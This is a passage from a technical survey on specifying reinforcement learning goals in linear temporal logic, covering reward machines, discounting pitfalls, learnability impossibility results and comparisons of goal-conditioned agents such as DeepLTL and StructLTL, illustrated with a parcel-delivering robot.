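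Suppose the hall lies between the office and the shelf. The way between hall and office is safe. Two routes join the hall and the shelf: a short passage past the top of the stairs, where the robot falls with probability 0.1 on each crossing, and a long detour with no stairs. The agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the job:

- From (office, delivered), the robot can stay put forever, so its probability of success is 1. After a fall it is 0.
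- From (hall, carrying), the robot walks safely to the office, so the probability is again 1.
- From (shelf, carrying), the passage gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the detour gives 1.
- From (hall, searching), the passage gives 0.9 times the value at the shelf, and the detour gives 1 times that value.

A robot that uses the passage both ways therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one that uses it only one way succeeds with probability 0.9. The LTL agent takes the detour both ways, which succeeds with probability 1.0.

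If the detour is closed, the agent's best probability of satisfying the goal is 0.81, so it takes the passage despite a 19% risk of falling down the stairs. Staying in the hall would give it a probability of 0, the same as falling.

On larger floors the agent does the same calculation with one equation for each pair. The value of a pair is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average value of the pairs it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Standard methods such as linear programming solve these equations in time that grows polynomially with the size of the product. When the calculation is slow, it is usually because a large automaton has made the product large.

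### What memory is worth

A policy that depends only on the robot's square can't do this job reliably, because the robot has to turn from the hall towards the shelf before it has collected the parcel and towards the office afterwards.

The robot could toss a coin. Suppose the detour is closed and the robot turns towards the shelf with probability p each time it is in the hall. Once in the office it has to stay there, because it can't tell a delivery from an empty-handed visit, and if it kept going out again it would eventually fall. To succeed, it must turn towards the shelf at first, survive two crossings and then turn towards the office. Each time it turns back to the shelf with the parcel already in hand, it has to survive two more crossings. This gives a success probability of

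0.81 × p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − 0.81p).

The best choice, p ≈ 0.70, succeeds with probability about 0.39. If the agent can remember whether it has the parcel, this rises to 0.81. The automaton's state supplies that memory, and the agent needs no other, because there is always a policy that depends only on the current pair of environment state and automaton state and achieves the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula.

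### Goals that never finish

The parcel robot can reach a point where it only has to stay put. Under the goal G F base, the robot has to keep returning to base, so the agent must find a part of the world where it can keep doing this forever.

An *end component* is a set of states, with one or more permitted actions for each, where no permitted action can lead out of the set and the robot can get from any state in the set to any other using only permitted actions. In the product, an end component is *accepting* if it contains an accepting state of the automaton.

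For example, suppose the base opens off the hall and the floor between them is wet. The action "go to base" works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. From the base, the robot can always go back to the hall. The hall and the base, with these two actions, form an accepting end component. The chance of failing k times in a row is 0.1ᵏ, so the robot returns to base infinitely often with probability 1. A courtyard whose door locks behind the robot is also an end component, because the robot can wander there forever, but it isn't accepting.

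End components matter because, in a finite world, every policy ends up in one with probability 1. If the robot takes an action in some state infinitely often, and that action has a fixed chance of leading to the courtyard, then with probability 1 the robot also visits the courtyard infinitely often. The states and actions that recur forever therefore include every state those actions can lead to. So the probability of satisfying an LTL goal is the probability of ending up in an accepting end component and visiting its accepting states infinitely often. The agent first finds these components, which requires knowing only which transitions are possible, and then maximises the probability of reaching one, as it did with the parcel. In the parcel job, (office, delivered) with the action "stay" is an accepting end component.

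This makes small risks much more serious for goals that never finish. Suppose that every path to the base passes the stairs and that the robot has a 0.01 probability of falling each time it crosses them. It achieves F base with probability 0.99. For G F base it has to cross repeatedly, and its chance of surviving is 0.37 after 100 crossings and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Every policy therefore satisfies G F base with probability 0, so the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer a policy that keeps the robot patrolling for years to one that makes it fall immediately.

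### Making the automaton pay rewards

These calculations require a model of the world, or at least its transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent has to find a good policy from experience, and its algorithms use rewards to learn.

Adding a reward to each transition of the parcel automaton turns it into a reward machine, like the one Toro Icarte and colleagues use for the office task. With the designer's numbers from the first section, for example, the transition from "carrying" to "delivered" has a reward of 10, and a transition to "fallen" has a reward of −20. These rewards are Markov over pairs of square and automaton state, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use them unchanged.

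A designer still chooses the rewards in a reward machine, and these need not match any formula. Rewards can instead come from the formula itself if the agent receives 1 whenever a Büchi automaton for the formula is in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. Acceptance means visiting such states infinitely often, so the agent satisfies the formula by collecting rewards infinitely often. Abate and colleagues credit Hahn and others (2019) with a conversion under which maximising reward is the same as maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. Abate and colleagues say that no such conversion exists for Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition also includes states that the automaton may visit only finitely often. This is one reason researchers accept the awkward jumps of limit-deterministic Büchi automata.

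The simple version of this reward, with ordinary discounting, can favour the wrong policy. With γ = 0.99, the parcel robot at the shelf prefers the passage, with its 0.1 risk of a fall, once the detour is at least 11 steps longer. Abate and colleagues point to Hahn and others, Bozkurt and others (2020) and Voloshin and others (2023) for objectives that correct for this. Voloshin's version, *eventual discounting*, discounts only at visits to accepting states. This removes the penalty for a long detour, but as Jackermeier and Abate note, all policies that eventually reach a place then earn the same return for F a, however long they take. They therefore train their own agent with ordinary discounting and accept that it may give up some probability of success for speed.

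Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, finds the methods with guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to set the parameters the guarantee depends on, and because the algorithms need so much experience that they are costly or unusable.

### Agents that follow new formulas

An agent trained in this way can pursue only one formula. If the designer changes the order of two errands, the automaton changes and the agent has to train again. Since about 2020, researchers have trained goal-conditioned agents, whose policy takes the formula as an input. They train the policy on many random tasks and then test it on new formulas without further training. The new formulas combine propositions from training, so an agent that has never trained on "green zone" can't follow an instruction about green zones.

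The main design question is how to present the task to the policy. LTL2Action (2021) feeds the formula's syntax tree to a neural network. After each step it rewrites the formula to cover only what remains to be done, a technique that Abate and colleagues trace to Bacchus and Kabanza. After the pick-up, the parcel formula becomes F office and G(not stairs), and after the delivery only G(not stairs) remains. LTL2Action gives its reward when the formula becomes "true". G(not stairs) never becomes "true", so the agent would never get a reward for the parcel job. The method works only for guarantee goals, which the agent can complete in a finite number of steps.

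Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL instead extracts plans from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Each plan is a sequence of steps that each list labels to reach and labels to avoid. For the parcel job, the plan is to reach the parcel while avoiding the stairs, then reach the office while avoiding the stairs, then keep avoiding the stairs. In training, the agent gets random sequences, with a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid. The sequences become longer and harder as the agent improves. For a new formula, a search lists the paths through the automaton that lead to a cycle with an accepting state. Each path gives a sequence, and the agent follows the one that has the highest value under its learned value function.

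The search looks for cycles in the automaton rather than end components in the product. Such a cycle shows which labels would satisfy the formula, but not whether the robot can produce them in its environment, so the value function has to estimate that from experience.

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three simulated environments: LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with letters on some squares; ZoneEnv, where a robot with continuous movement drives between coloured zones; and FlatWorld, where several propositions can be true at once. They compared it with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, a 2023 system that pursues one proposition at a time. The table gives the range of success rates over the more complicated finite tasks. Each rate is an average over five training runs of 15 million steps.

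| Environment | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 0.97–1.00 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.41–0.79 |
| ZoneEnv | 0.90–0.98 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.14–0.93 |
| FlatWorld | 0.86–1.00 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.07–1.00 |

DeepLTL also needed fewer steps than GCRL-LTL on every LetterWorld and ZoneEnv task, typically about a third fewer in ZoneEnv. In FlatWorld, GCRL-LTL was faster on three of the five tasks, but it succeeded less often on all of them.

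### Tasks with many labels at once

DeepLTL treats every combination of true propositions as a separate item, which is a weakness when many combinations are possible. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) replaces the lists of combinations with short formulas such as "a and not c", so that an agent that can achieve a and b separately is more likely to achieve both together. The test environment is a chessboard on which the agent is the white king. A proposition such as "queen" is true on the black queen's square and on every square it attacks.

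On seven sets of finite tasks, the new agent succeeded in 74% to 99% of episodes and DeepLTL in 67% to 99%. The new agent's clearest gain was on one set where it scored 83% against DeepLTL's 69%, while DeepLTL was slightly ahead on another. On two sets of infinite tasks, the new agent averaged 86% and 77% against DeepLTL's 40% and 36%, but results varied greatly across the five training runs. DeepLTL's 40% has a standard deviation of 49 points, which is what two runs at 100% and three at 0% would give. The new agent's advantage may therefore be mainly that its training works at all more often, but five runs are too few to measure that well.

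Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) later published a fuller version, StructLTL, under the same title. They used ten training runs and added a simulated warehouse where the agent carries crates and vases between regions. One task is to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes, DeepLTL in 67% and LTL2Action in 41%. The gaps were smaller on some tasks, and on one warehouse task DeepLTL succeeded more often than StructLTL (88% against 80%). Another test used conditions that joined three propositions with "and", after the agents had trained on conditions that joined at most two. StructLTL's success rates ranged from 77% to 97%, and DeepLTL's from 4% to 78%.

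For infinite tasks, Jackermeier and colleagues counted how often the agent completed an accepting cycle of the automaton within 1,000 steps. StructLTL completed more of these cycles than DeepLTL on 17 of 18 tasks.

### One sub-goal at a time, or the whole task?

Researchers disagree about how far ahead the policy should look. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue for giving it only the next sub-goal. Their system, GenZ-LTL, treats whatever the agent must avoid as a hard constraint rather than a penalty of −1, because the agent could trade a penalty against other rewards, but hitting something it must avoid makes the formula impossible to satisfy. Using a single sub-goal also allows simpler observations. If the agent must reach green and avoid blue and yellow, its sensors can report just the distance to the target and the distance to the nearest thing to avoid,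 without their colours. If a sub-goal takes too long, the agent switches to an alternative.

The objection is that the best way to do the first subtask can depend on the second. Abate and colleagues built a small example with two rooms, each containing a parcel. One room also has a hammer and the other a wrench, and one-way conveyor belts prevent the agent from leaving a room once it has entered. The goal is either F(parcel and F hammer) or F(parcel and F wrench), with equal probability. An agent that sees only "get a parcel" has to pick a room without knowing which tool it will need, so it succeeds at most half the time. Their agent, SemLTL, takes the whole task into account and learned to choose the right room.

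StructLTL's tests included a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple zone makes all green zones disappear. On the five tasks that need no foresight, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92% to 100% of episodes, about as often as StructLTL, and needed fewer steps. On the three tasks that do need foresight, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49% to 65% of episodes, compared with 78% to 89% for DeepLTL and at least 92% for StructLTL. GenZ-LTL's simplified sensors also can't be used in the warehouse, where the agent has to attend to several facts at once, and its results without those sensors were worse in ZoneEnv too.

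For the most systematic comparison so far, *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) rewrote six systems, including all those named above, in a common framework with four environments. They did this because success rates from different papers are hard to compare when the programs, tasks and test procedures differ. Training ten copies of GenZ-LTL took 3.7 minutes instead of 13.4 hours. They found that the general methods that can plan ahead struggle as the number of propositions grows, while the methods that cope better with many propositions can't plan ahead and rely on simplifications made for a particular environment.

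### Large automata and teams

DeepLTL builds the whole automaton and lists the paths through it before the agent moves, which can be impossible when the automaton is large. Abate and colleagues tested it on LetterWorld tasks where the agent must complete any one of six four-letter sequences while avoiding another letter throughout. The automata for these tasks had 1,072 states on average, and DeepLTL had not chosen its first action after ten minutes.

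SemLTL avoids the problem by constructing automaton states only when the robot reaches them. Its translation labels each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied, and the policy takes numerical features of that formula as input. One feature roughly measures how close the task is to completion. It treats each temporal part of the formula as a true-or-false variable and gives the share of combinations that make the whole formula true. The parcel formula has two parts joined by "and", so one combination in four works and the score is 0.25. After delivery, only G(not stairs) is left and the score rises to 0.5. The measure is crude enough that the formula "F r and G(not r)" also scores 0.25, though nothing can satisfy it.

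On the tasks where DeepLTL timed out, SemLTL succeeded in 91% of episodes and constructed about seven automaton states per episode. LTL2Action, which also avoids building the whole automaton, succeeded in 12%. DeepLTL remained competitive where it could finish its search, succeeding in 98% of episodes on one group of ZoneEnv tasks, compared with 93% for SemLTL.

The size problem gets worse with several robots. If ten robots each have a parcel job with the four-state automaton above, their joint automaton has up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) states, before any rules about cooperation. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) keeps the automata separate. A central planner samples combinations of compatible sub-goals and assigns them to the robots, and each robot then acts on its own policy. The goal language has convenient operators for cooperation. One, "a requires b", means the same as the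 badge formula, (not a) U b, except that different robots may be responsible for a and b. Another requires at least m robots to be in a given place at the same time. The paper reports much better results than existing methods on new tasks in simulated navigation.

### Where the labels come from

All of these systems, except those designed to work without correct labels, assume that the agent is given correct labels for conditions such as being in the green zone or holding the crate. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) studies agents that must learn to recognise such conditions themselves while also learning to follow many formulas.

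Agents may also have to deal with new objects, as well as new formulas. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on handling objects such as taps, bins and dispensers, some of which were not in the training set. The success rate with dispensers fell from 75% on familiar ones to 22% on new ones for a baseline that represents the task as a finite automaton, and from 66% to 26% for one that uses a recurrent neural network. An automaton can track the order of the steps correctly even when the robot fails to operate the object.

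## Can a temporal logic goal be replaced by a reward function without loss?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise discounted rewards, so an easy way to pursue an LTL goal would be to translate it into rewards and use one of these algorithms. For F goal, the designer can give the robot a reward of 1 the first time it acts from a goal state and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal at step k then gives a return of γᵏ, and never reaching it gives 0. Every successful trajectory has a higher return than every unsuccessful one, but a robot that maximises its expected return can still choose the wrong action.

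### Two failures of discounting

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot has two actions. The first reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.9, and otherwise never does. The second reaches the goal for certain, but takes 20 steps. The expected returns are 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818. The reward maximiser therefore takes the first action, although the second satisfies the formula with probability 1.

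Discounted reward fails in the opposite direction for safety goals. For G(not bad), the designer can give a penalty of 1 the first time something bad happens. Suppose one action leads to certain disaster at step 1,000, while another brings a 0.1 chance of disaster at the next step and is safe from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected penalties are 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The reward maximiser therefore chooses the first action and satisfies the formula with probability 0, although the second would have satisfied it with probability 0.9.

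A discount factor nearer 1 repairs both cases. With γ = 0.995, the 20-step route is worth 0.905 and the gamble 0.896. With γ = 0.998, the late disaster costs 0.135 and the early risk 0.0998. But each repair works only up to a certain delay:

| Discount factor | Longest certain route that the robot prefers to the 0.9 chance |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11 steps |
| 0.995 | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 106 steps |
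| 0.9999 | 1,054 steps |

Similarly, with γ = 0.998 the robot goes back to choosing certain disaster if the disaster comes at step 2,000 instead of step 1,000.

For goals like these two, every finite environment has a discount factor γ that is high enough. As γ approaches 1, the return of each policy approaches its probability of success, or minus its probability of disaster, and the robot has only finitely many simple policies to compare. But the designer has to know the environment before choosing γ, because any γ is too low for some other environment.

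### Why discounted returns can't match the truth of a formula

Discounted returns depend very little on the distant future. Suppose all rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, and two trajectories agree for the first T steps. They earn the same rewards over those steps. After that, their rewards can differ by at most Rmax − Rmin at each step, so their returns differ by at most

γᵀ(Rmax − Rmin) + γᵀ⁺¹(Rmax − Rmin) + … = γᵀ(Rmax − Rmin) ÷ (1 − γ).

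With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, two trajectories that agree for the first 1,000 steps have returns within 0.0043 of each other. They can still differ in whether they satisfy a formula. If both stay off the stairs for those 1,000 steps and only one steps onto them later, only that one violates G(not stairs).

A discounted return can therefore equal the truth value of a formula only if the formula is finitary. Suppose the return were 1 for every trajectory that satisfies the formula and 0 for every one that violates it. If T is large enough that the bound given above is less than 1, two trajectories that agree for T steps must have the same return, and so the same truth value. The first T steps then always determine whether the formula is true, which is the definition of a finitary formula. The argument still works if the rewards depend on the past, so a reward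 machine doesn't help.

Rewards can match a finitary formula exactly. For X X office, a reward machine can count to step 2 and give a reward of 1 ÷ 0.99² ≈ 1.02 if the robot is then at the office. After discounting, the return is exactly 1 if the formula is satisfied and 0 if it is not.

An agent may not need an exact match, however. If nothing in the environment depends on chance, a fixed plan leads to a single trajectory, and the rewards for F goal put every successful trajectory above every failure. A reward maximiser there reaches the goal whenever it can. *Skill Machines* assumes deterministic dynamics so that the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. This assumption excludes environments where actions can have random effects, such as a robot slipping.

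Even determinism doesn't guarantee a lossless replacement for goals that never finish. Suppose a robot with the goal G F base gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the base. If it spends ten steps there and then permanently locks itself out, its return with γ = 0.99 is 9.6. If it visits once every 100 steps forever, its return is only 1.6, although only the second trajectory satisfies the formula.

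### Preserving only the best policies

The continuity argument doesn't rule out a weaker kind of translation. A translation is *optimality-preserving* if every policy that is best for the rewards is also best for the original goal. This is enough for an agent that maximises the return, even if the return doesn't equal the truth of the formula on every trajectory.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, such a translation is easy but useless, because producing it involves solving the problem that the robot was supposed to solve. The designer can calculate the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, then write a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the robot follows that policy.

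In reinforcement learning, the designer usually knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities. To be useful there, a translation must produce rewards that work whatever those probabilities are. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no translation into discounted rewards can do this, even for a formula as simple as F goal.

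Their proof uses a world with four states: a start, a goal, a waiting room and a dead end. At the start, the robot can try for the goal directly or go to the waiting room. They suppose that one choice of rewards and discount factor works for all probabilities, then consider two cases.

In the first case, the direct action always succeeds and the waiting room has no exit. The direct action is the only correct choice, so its return must exceed the return of waiting forever by some ε > 0.

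In the second case, the direct action has a very small chance of leading to the dead end, and the waiting room has an exit to the goal that opens with a very small probability at each step. A robot that waits reaches the goal with probability 1, so waiting is now the only correct choice. For some large T, everything after step T adds at most ε/2 to the return. If the exit opens rarely enough, the robot is almost certainly still waiting after T steps, so the return from waiting is close to what it was without an exit. The return from the direct action has barely fallen, so the reward maximiser still takes that action, which is now wrong.

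Suppose the direct action succeeds with probability 0.99 and the exit opens with probability 0.001 at each step. With the simple reward used above and γ = 0.99, the direct action is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth 0.09.

The proof doesn't assume that rewards are Markov, or even that a finite machine can calculate them, so the result covers every bounded reward that depends on the past. Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety goals.

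### Changing the environment as well

The theorem assumes that the robot's environment stays as it is. But researchers can train the agent in an altered environment, provided they can simulate it without knowing the original probabilities. Two of the corrections mentioned in the previous section, by Hahn and others (2019) and by Bozkurt and others (2020), do this.

In Hahn's version, each visit to an accepting state of the automaton ends the trajectory in a special final state with probability 1 − λ. An agent that would otherwise keep visiting accepting states forever reaches this final state with probability 1. The agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching the final state, which also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula if λ is close enough to 1.

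How close is close enough depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the goal is G F base and there are two bases. The robot gets into the north base with probability 0.9 and can then return to it forever. If it doesn't get in, it is stuck outside. It can always get into the south base, but each time it leaves, there is a 0.0001 chance that the door locks behind it for good. Choosing the north base satisfies the goal with probability 0.9, while choosing the south base satisfies it with probability 0 because the door eventually locks.

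With λ = 0.99, however, the robot reaches the special final state with probability 0.9 at the north base and 0.99 at the south base, because the simulated ending usually comes long before the door locks. The robot chooses correctly only if λ is above about 0.9991. If the door were less likely to lock, λ would have to be higher still, and the designer doesn't know that probability. Bozkurt's method uses different discount factors in different states, but according to Alur and colleagues, it also works only above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities. In practice, researchers use a large default value and hope it is large enough.

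Eventual discounting, from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) by Voloshin and others, discounts per visit to an accepting state rather than per step. This corrects the first failure in this section but doesn't help with the two bases. A trajectory with k visits to accepting states has a return of (1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ). Apart from the constant factor 1 ÷ (1 − γ), this is the probability of reaching Hahn's final state within k visits when λ = γ. With γ = 0.99, the robot therefore chooses the south base again. Le, Wagner and colleagues say in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) that translations of this type generally preserve optimality only with a suitable discount factor, and that choosing one requires exact knowledge of the transition probabilities.

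### Small errors about the environment

LTL goals are also more sensitive than discounted rewards to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. An agent that maximises discounted rewards will still choose a nearly optimal policy despite such errors, but an agent with an LTL goal can choose the worst policy because of an arbitrarily small error.

Alur and colleagues give an example, adapted from Littman and others (2017), which we retell here with the stairs. The robot stands on a landing and must satisfy G(not stairs). It is safe forever if it stays, and certain to end up on the stairs if it walks forward. Suppose its estimates are off by one in a million, so that it estimates a one-in-a-million risk of falling at each step if it stays, and a one-in-a-million chance of missing the stairs if it walks forward. On these estimates, staying forever fails with probability 1, because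 the robot must eventually fall, while walking forward succeeds with probability 0.000001. The LTL agent therefore walks forward and is certain to fail, although it would have been certain to succeed by staying.

A reward maximiser with γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for falling would stay, because on the same estimates the expected discounted penalty is about 0.0001 for staying and about 0.99 for walking forward.

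Alur and colleagues use this difference to prove a second impossibility result. A translation is *robust* if nearly optimal policies for the rewards are always nearly optimal for the formula. No robust translation exists from safety goals to discounted rewards, even if the designer may alter the environment, as long as each step in the altered environment uses at most a fixed number of steps in the original. They leave open whether a translation without that limit could be robust, but note that simulating a single step of the altered environment might then take unboundedly long.

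### How much experience is enough?

An agent could also learn to satisfy a formula without translating it into rewards. Yang and colleagues asked whether any method, with or without rewards, can guarantee a good policy after a limited amount of experience.

Their standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it samples must be at most polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, and can't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that one exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary.

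The main argument compares two environments. In both, the robot stands in a lobby with a left button and a right button. In the first, the left button opens the way to the goal with probability p, and the right button drops the robot into a locked cellar with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the buttons are swapped. In both environments, the robot can reach the goal with probability 1 by pressing the correct button until something happens, however small p is. If it keeps pressing the wrong one, it ends up in the cellar with probability 1.

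The robot can learn which environment it is in only by seeing a button work. After N presses, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the robot can then do no better than guess. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 presses if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of presses is enough for all environments.

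The same two environments cause no trouble for a discounted reward. If p is one in a million and γ = 0.99, pressing the correct button yields a return of only about 0.0001, so the robot loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong one. Discounted rewards are learnable because when learning takes too long, the outcome hardly affects the return.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary formula by changing the labels. Each such formula has a repeating pattern of labels that satisfies it if continued forever, but at any point some other continuation would violate it, or the other way round. For G(not stairs), the pattern is staying in the hall. If the lobby and the goal are labelled "hall" and the cellar "stairs", choosing the correct button is the same problem as before. The proof holds even if the agent can try any action from any state, which a physical robot could not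 do.

In the other direction, Yang and colleagues turn a finitary formula into a reward over a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms already exist for rewards of this kind.

They also tested published algorithms, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt, on the two-button problem. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples. As p fell, the number of samples Bozkurt's method needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply, and the other algorithms followed the same pattern. The tests show that the problem arises in methods researchers use, but only the proof shows that it must arise in every algorithm.

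LTL goals can still be learnable in a given environment. If p is 0.001, a robot in the lobby will probably find the correct button within a few thousand presses, but neither the robot nor its designer can say beforehand how many presses will be enough. Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety goals have no PAC algorithm, but they point out that existing methods often work well in practice, perhaps because realistic environments have structure that the worst cases lack.

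### What extra knowledge makes possible

Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If a robot then crosses the top of the stairs 2,995 times without falling, the designer can be 95% confident that a fall is impossible there. If a fall were possible, the robot would have fallen at least once in those crossings with probability at least 0.95. Without the lower limit, the same 2,995 crossings would not rule out a one-in-a-million risk per crossing, and at that risk a robot that crosses forever would eventually fall.

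Several published guarantees depend on knowledge of this kind. According to Yang and colleagues, the guarantee of Brázdil and others (2014) requires knowing the smallest transition probability, while that of Fu and Topcu (2014) depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) lists Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) among works whose PAC guarantees rest on a quantity the agent can't observe. A designer might know such a quantity for a board game or a machine with documented failure rates, but probably not for an office full of people.

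The designer can also accept a weaker guarantee. Ashok and others (2019) let the agent learn for a fixed time and then report a policy and a bound on how far that policy may be from the best one. In a bad case the bound is 1, so the policy could be as poor as possible.

Adding a deadline makes the goal finitary and therefore learnable. But the goal "stay off the stairs for 1,000 time steps" doesn't require the robot to stay off them after that.

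### Average rewards

The agent can maximise its long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. This removes the problem of delay, since no finite beginning of a trajectory affects the average. For F goal, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot first reaches the goal. The average is then 1 if the robot ever gets there and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. In the first example of this section, the two actions have expected averages of 0.9 and 1. Alur and colleagues prove that reachability and safety goals always have a translation of this kind.

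The reward machine's memory is essential. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step it can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. If rewards depend only on the current step, a car that visits once and then stays put forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because in both cases almost every step is "stay where you are". No choice of such rewards can separate the two policies, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A reward machine can separate them by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 at each step while the count is exactly one.

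Recurrence goals are harder. For G F base, a machine might give a reward of 1 at each step the robot spends at the base. This ranks a policy with a 0.9 chance of staying at the base forever (expected average 0.9) above one that is certain to visit it every 100 steps (average 0.01). A machine that keeps giving the reward for 100 steps after each visit fixes this case, but fails if the visits are 10,000 steps apart. Alur and colleagues proved that no finite machine that reads only the labels works for G F base in every environment. They left open whether a designer could succeed by building a different machine for each set of states and actions.

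Le and colleagues showed that every LTL goal can be replaced by a reward function without loss. Their translation also covers all ω-regular goals, the wider class that automata over infinite trajectories can recognise. The translation uses the accepting end components from the previous section, which are the parts of the product where the agent can keep satisfying its goal forever.

Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside such a component doesn't ensure that the robot satisfies the goal. If the hall and the base form one, and the robot can also wait in the hall, it could wait there forever and collect the full reward without ever returning to base. Le and colleagues therefore pick one action for each state, such as "go to base" in the hall and "go to hall" at the base, so that following these actions forever satisfies the goal. The reward machine gives 1 per step until the robot takes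 a different action, and 0 from then on.

To pick the actions, the designer must know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. If the designer doesn't know which are possible, the machine records every transition the robot has experienced and chooses the actions as if no others existed. Each new transition can change the choice. If the robot keeps taking the same actions in the same states, it will, with probability 1, eventually experience every transition those actions can cause, so a mistaken choice can't earn the full reward forever.

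This translation preserves optimality without knowledge of the transition probabilities, but the reward machine can be enormous. A floor with 100 squares and an automaton with four states give 400 combined states. With four actions, there are 400 × 4 × 400 = 640,000 conceivable transitions, and the machine may need a different memory state for each of the 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets of these transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

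The translation also guarantees little about policies that do not maximise reward. A robot that waits one step in the hall before each return to base satisfies G F base with probability 1, but its long-run average reward is 0 because waiting was not the chosen action. A robot that never goes to the base gets the same average. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) argue for a stricter standard, under which a translation must rank all policies in the same order as the original goal, because training often fails to find the best policy and the ranking of the others then affects what the agent learns. By this standard, which they apply to policies without memory, LTL can express tasks that neither discounted reward machines nor average rewards can.

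### Learning in the limit

The result of Yang and colleagues also rules out a PAC guarantee for average-reward agents, since a translation that preserves nearly optimal policies would turn such a guarantee into one for LTL. An agent can still learn *in the limit*, where its policies approach the best satisfaction probability as its experience grows without bound.

Le and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn optimal policies in the limit for every LTL goal. Their algorithm translates the goal into average rewards and then solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum (about 1.64), so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The rising discount factor eventually becomes high enough for the agent's environment. From some round on, every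 policy the algorithm produces is optimal, but the agent cannot tell when it has reached that round.

In a 2025 thesis, Shao presents a newer algorithm for LTL goals and describes it as provably optimal and more sample-efficient than earlier methods. If the result of Yang and colleagues is right, no fixed number of samples is enough for this algorithm in every environment.

Chang and Bansal (October 2026) instead remove the discount factor from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Their algorithm, Quasar, fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of failed final states at 0. After each step, it moves the value of the action just taken towards the value of the best action in the next state. In this section's first example, the two estimates would converge to 0.9 and 1.

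The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on the discount factor. Without discounting, the equations that define the values may have more than one solution. Suppose a robot in the hall can either take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.9 or wait. Waiting leaves it in the hall, so waiting and being in the hall have the same value. Setting both values to 1 satisfies the equations, although the true value is 0.9. Chang and Bansal exclude such cases by assuming that the states before the end of the task contain no end component, so that every policy finishes with probability 1. The expected time to finish then replaces the discount factor in the proof, and the agent doesn't need to know it. If the robot never has more than 100 expected steps left, a round of exact updates multiplies a suitably weighted error by at most 0.99, just as γ = 0.99 would in the discounted case.

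Earlier algorithms with a guarantee of convergence, including that of Le and colleagues, estimate the transition probabilities. For a product with 400 states and four actions, this can require storing 640,000 probabilities, while Quasar stores 1,600 values and 1,600 counters. Chang and Bansal report that, on a standard set of verification benchmarks, a variant of Quasar converged to the best value every time and used orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

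An ordinary office floor doesn't meet their assumption, because the robot can walk up and down the hall forever without finishing. The designer can fix this by merging each region where the robot could stay forever into a single state, but this again requires knowing which transitions are possible. Even then, the guarantee of convergence puts no limit on how long it takes to learn a good policy.

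## What can rewards express that a formula cannot, and is either language stronger?

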